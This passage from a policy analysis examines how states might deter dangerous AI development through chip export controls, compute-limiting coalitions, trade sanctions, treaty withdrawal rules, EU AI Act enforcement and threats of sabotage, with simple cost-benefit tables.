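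Belfield would rely on chips alone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members from exporting nuclear material to countries without international safeguards on it, and his "Secure Chips Agreement" would apply the same rule to large quantities of the best AI chips. An importing country would have to regulate its leading developers and satisfy an international agency that its rules worked. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list, so the agreement could start with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Countries could not escape it for long by stockpiling, because chips go out of date quickly.

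The plan would begin with a register of chips and random audits. Later chips might work only while they kept receiving signed permission from an outside authority. This would extend the threat to chips a country already owned, whereas an ordinary export ban does not harm a country with 100,000 chips until it needs more.

Belfield's plan also provides the assurance that the present American controls lack, because a country that returned to the rules could buy chips again. He argues that this would make the plan less hostile to China than those controls. But he expects the inspecting agency to consist of American allies, without China, and Beijing might well see that as the existing controls with foreign inspectors added. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips, could resent the rules too, as many states resent a nuclear treaty that lets only some countries have the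 bomb. A chip embargo is also a weak threat against the United States, whose own companies design most of the chips.

### Agreements to prevent superintelligence

Two other proposals aim to stop any state from building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the United States and China to lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about four times the upper limit. Existing models could keep running, but anyone with more than 16 H100 AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

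At the speed assumed in the earlier calculations, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A hidden cluster of that size would become dangerous as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years of such progress, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about ten weeks. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, a restriction far more intrusive than counting aircraft.

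Countries that stayed outside the coalition would first lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. If one of them worked towards superintelligence, the coalition would turn to diplomacy and sanctions, and then to other ways of disrupting the project. Members could keep using their chips under supervision, and the coalition might offer them security or access to AI infrastructure.

A violation by the United States or China would be the hardest to punish, because no other country could hurt either of them as much as they could hurt each other. If China broke the limits, the United States could impose sanctions and resume its own training. Resuming training would restart the race, which would be a severe penalty if China's government feared a race but not if it expected to win.

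A 2025 proposal by the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI would start without either superpower. Middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but no realistic chance of winning an AI race, would form a coalition that took effect once its members had at least a fifth of both world GDP and world population. Members would refuse to sell AI hardware and software to outsiders and would restrict imports of AI services from them.

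The penalties would rise as an outsider's AI research crossed successive agreed limits. Tighter export controls would come first, then targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defense. Members would impose each penalty jointly, so that the outsider had to spread its retaliation over all of them. Like the rising tariff described earlier, this scale leaves an offender with something to lose at every stage.

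A coalition with a fifth of world GDP would still be weak against a superpower. If it supplied a third of a large economy's imports, cutting them off would reduce that economy's income by about 0.7 per cent, according to the trade formula used earlier. Hagen and Schneider's climate coalitions needed more than half of world GDP to survive retaliation. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, objects that the plan gives members no way to back out and large rewards for deserting. Washington could, for example, offer the first country to leave cheap access to its best AI.

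Members that supply the chip industry could make a much stronger threat. The Netherlands alone could stop sales of ASML's most advanced machines, which American AI also depends on. Leicht agrees that such countries have leverage, though he thinks using it would be economically suicidal.

| Proposal | Who punishes | What triggers the penalty | What a compliant state receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | All certified countries | Lack of a certificate | Access to markets and chips, and help with monitoring |
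| Belfield | Countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment | Failure to meet international safeguards | Large quantities of the best chips |
| Scher and colleagues | A coalition led by the United States and China | Staying outside, or working towards superintelligence | Supervised use of chips, and possibly security |
| Conjecture and ControlAI | Middle powers acting together | AI research beyond agreed limits | Normal trade with members |

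### How large would the trade loss have to be?

The earlier rule, B ≤ dT, compared a yearly gain B that began at once with a yearly trade loss T that began a year later. An AI project pays off later, if it pays off at all. Suppose Southland's leaders see a chance p that their project will bring them decisive power after five years, and suppose they value that power at V a year from then on. If the trade loss lasts for ever, they do better to hold back when

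p × d⁵ × V ≤ dT.

Nobody can measure V. Leaders who expect somewhat faster growth might put it at 10 per cent of GDP a year. Leaders who think the winner will rule the loser might put it at 100 per cent or more. With d at 0.95, this table shows the trade loss needed to deter them, as a percentage of GDP:

| Chance of success | V = 10% of GDP | V = 50% | V = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
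| 20% | 1.6 | 8.1 | 16.3 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 20.4 | 40.7 |

By the earlier estimate, a large economy would lose about 2.1 per cent of its income if it lost all its foreign trade, and a more open economy would lose about 5.6 per cent. Even a complete and permanent embargo would therefore deter the large economy in only three of the nine cases, and the more open economy in five.

These figures make the threat look stronger than it is, because a state with decisive power would be unlikely to keep tolerating sanctions. If sanctions end after four years, either because the project succeeds or because it fails and the state gives it up, every number in the table becomes more than five times as large. Even the smallest rises to 2.2 per cent, slightly more than the large economy could lose.

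Southland's own fear of AI could change the result far more than a tariff would. If its leaders see a 20 per cent chance of winning power worth 50 per cent of GDP a year, their expected gain is 10 per cent of GDP. If they also see an 8 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost them everything, the expected gain falls to 2 per cent, and a lasting trade loss of 1.6 per cent would be enough to deter them, instead of 8.1 per cent. If they put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent, they would expect no gain from going ahead.

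Assurance that a rival will also stop has a similar effect. Of the 50 per cent of GDP in that example, perhaps 40 comes from the fear that Northland will build the system first and dominate Southland. If Northland stopped too, and Southland could verify it, Southland's incentive to continue would fall to the remaining 10 per cent, and the trade loss needed to deter it would again fall to 1.6 per cent. A threat is therefore much more likely to work if the country making it also stops building.

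### Would leaders accept any economic cost?

Critics of the middle-powers plan argue that leaders who thought superintelligence was only a few years away would accept enormous economic losses to get it first. According to the proposal itself, even complete isolation might not stop them by then. The failure of sanctions against Iraq and North Korea supports the critics.

But the objection applies to leaders who are already convinced. In the table, leaders who see a 5 per cent chance of success are ten times easier to deter than those who see a 50 per cent chance. If governments made the threat while their rivals still had doubts, it might not need to be ruinous.

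Supporters of the plan also reply that sanctions would delay a dangerous system even if they failed to change anyone's mind. Tariffs would cause little delay, since a slightly poorer superpower could still afford its data centres, but withholding chips would cause more. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A state that lost nine tenths of its compute but kept up with that progress would make up the loss in about two years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest. Two years might be enough to negotiate inspections, but seven months probably would not be.

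Trade threats may also weaken as AI improves. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that middle powers will lose much of their diplomatic leverage if companies in the superpowers automate large parts of their economies. A country whose machines can make what it used to import has less trade to lose, so T would shrink just as leaders became surer of success.

### How could a state leave an AI agreement?

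A government might be able to escape the limits without breaking them, because most treaties let members leave. In 2002 the United States left a treaty limiting missile defences, and in 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how the option to leave would affect a treaty between China and the members of NATO that capped training compute.

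Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, and if the members could not accept them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also leave early, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events. The main worry is an outsider that suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest anyone has built a leading data centre is about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider could overtake them.

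The same four months would give the other members very little time to organise sanctions, while a departing state could use that time to prepare. By the earlier rough calculation, 30,000 H100s could then finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations a little over three months after the state left. To deter this, the other members would have to agree in advance on penalties for leaving. The schemes of Trager and colleagues and of Scher and colleagues already do part of this, since they restrict trade with any country outside the agreement, including former members.

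Under a fixed term, developers who expected the cap to expire would prepare to expand, and if the penalties expired with it, a state that cheated in the final year would face them for only a few months. But if governments have no acceptable way out, they may refuse to sign or may break the rules. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause only if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

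Finke assumes that members cannot shut down one another's chips. The great powers would then face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is most valuable to a state that still needs to trade with others, and Finke is unsure whether a state with advanced AI would need to.

### Can access to the European market restrain developers?

The European Union already makes access to its market conditional on how companies handle AI risks. Its AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models wherever they are based, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

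The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. For a company with revenue of €50 billion, the largest fine would be €1.5 billion. If the company earned a fifth of that revenue in Europe, exclusion would cost it up to €10 billion in sales a year.

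Such sums can outweigh what a company would save by skipping a safety test. They deter companies because what a company gains from careless deployment is mostly money, whereas a government may be pursuing military power. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, and a state that built a dangerous system for its own intelligence service would not need European customers.

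Companies have changed their products worldwide to meet European rules. Trager and colleagues point to Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, which adopted the EU's privacy policy to keep access to its market. Leicht doubts that this will happen again with AI. He thinks Europe's privacy law succeeded partly because officials worked it out before politicians and the public paid much attention, whereas AI now gets a great deal. He considers the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice a very effective tool, but he expects developers to ask the American government for help as soon as a rule becomes burdensome. American threats have already helped to stall the carbon price on shipping, which supports his concern. Large fines or a withdrawal order that survived American pressure would be good evidence against his view.

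### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers will deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage, not by relying on trade. A state that feared a rival's project would disable it by cyberattack or, if necessary, military force, and the rival, knowing this, would hold back. Like counter-geoengineering, this threat does not depend on how much the target needs trade.

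Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims, using the example of an American lead. The claims are that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (70 per cent likely), that China would then take action that delayed American AI by at least six months (60 per cent), and that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent). Multiplied together, these give a probability of about 25 per cent. The estimates are one researcher's judgments, but they show how an argument can seem plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole.

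Sabotage would lower p, the chance that the project succeeds, whereas sanctions raise the cost of attempting it. If sabotage reduced that chance from 20 to 5 per cent in the earlier example, the trade loss needed to deter the state would fall from 8.1 to 2.0 per cent of GDP. The two threats could therefore reinforce each other. But if a government discovers it has made a mistake, it cannot undo an attack on another nuclear power as it can lift a tariff. There is also no obvious point at which ordinary AI development becomes dangerous enough to justify an attack, so the leading state could keep expanding in steps too small to seem worth a war.

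Delaney thinks a stable result would still depend on verification, because otherwise each side would be tempted to restart its work in secret. He expects that a China worried enough to attack would be willing to limit its own AI in return for American restraint. If China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, he thinks the United States would probably escalate.
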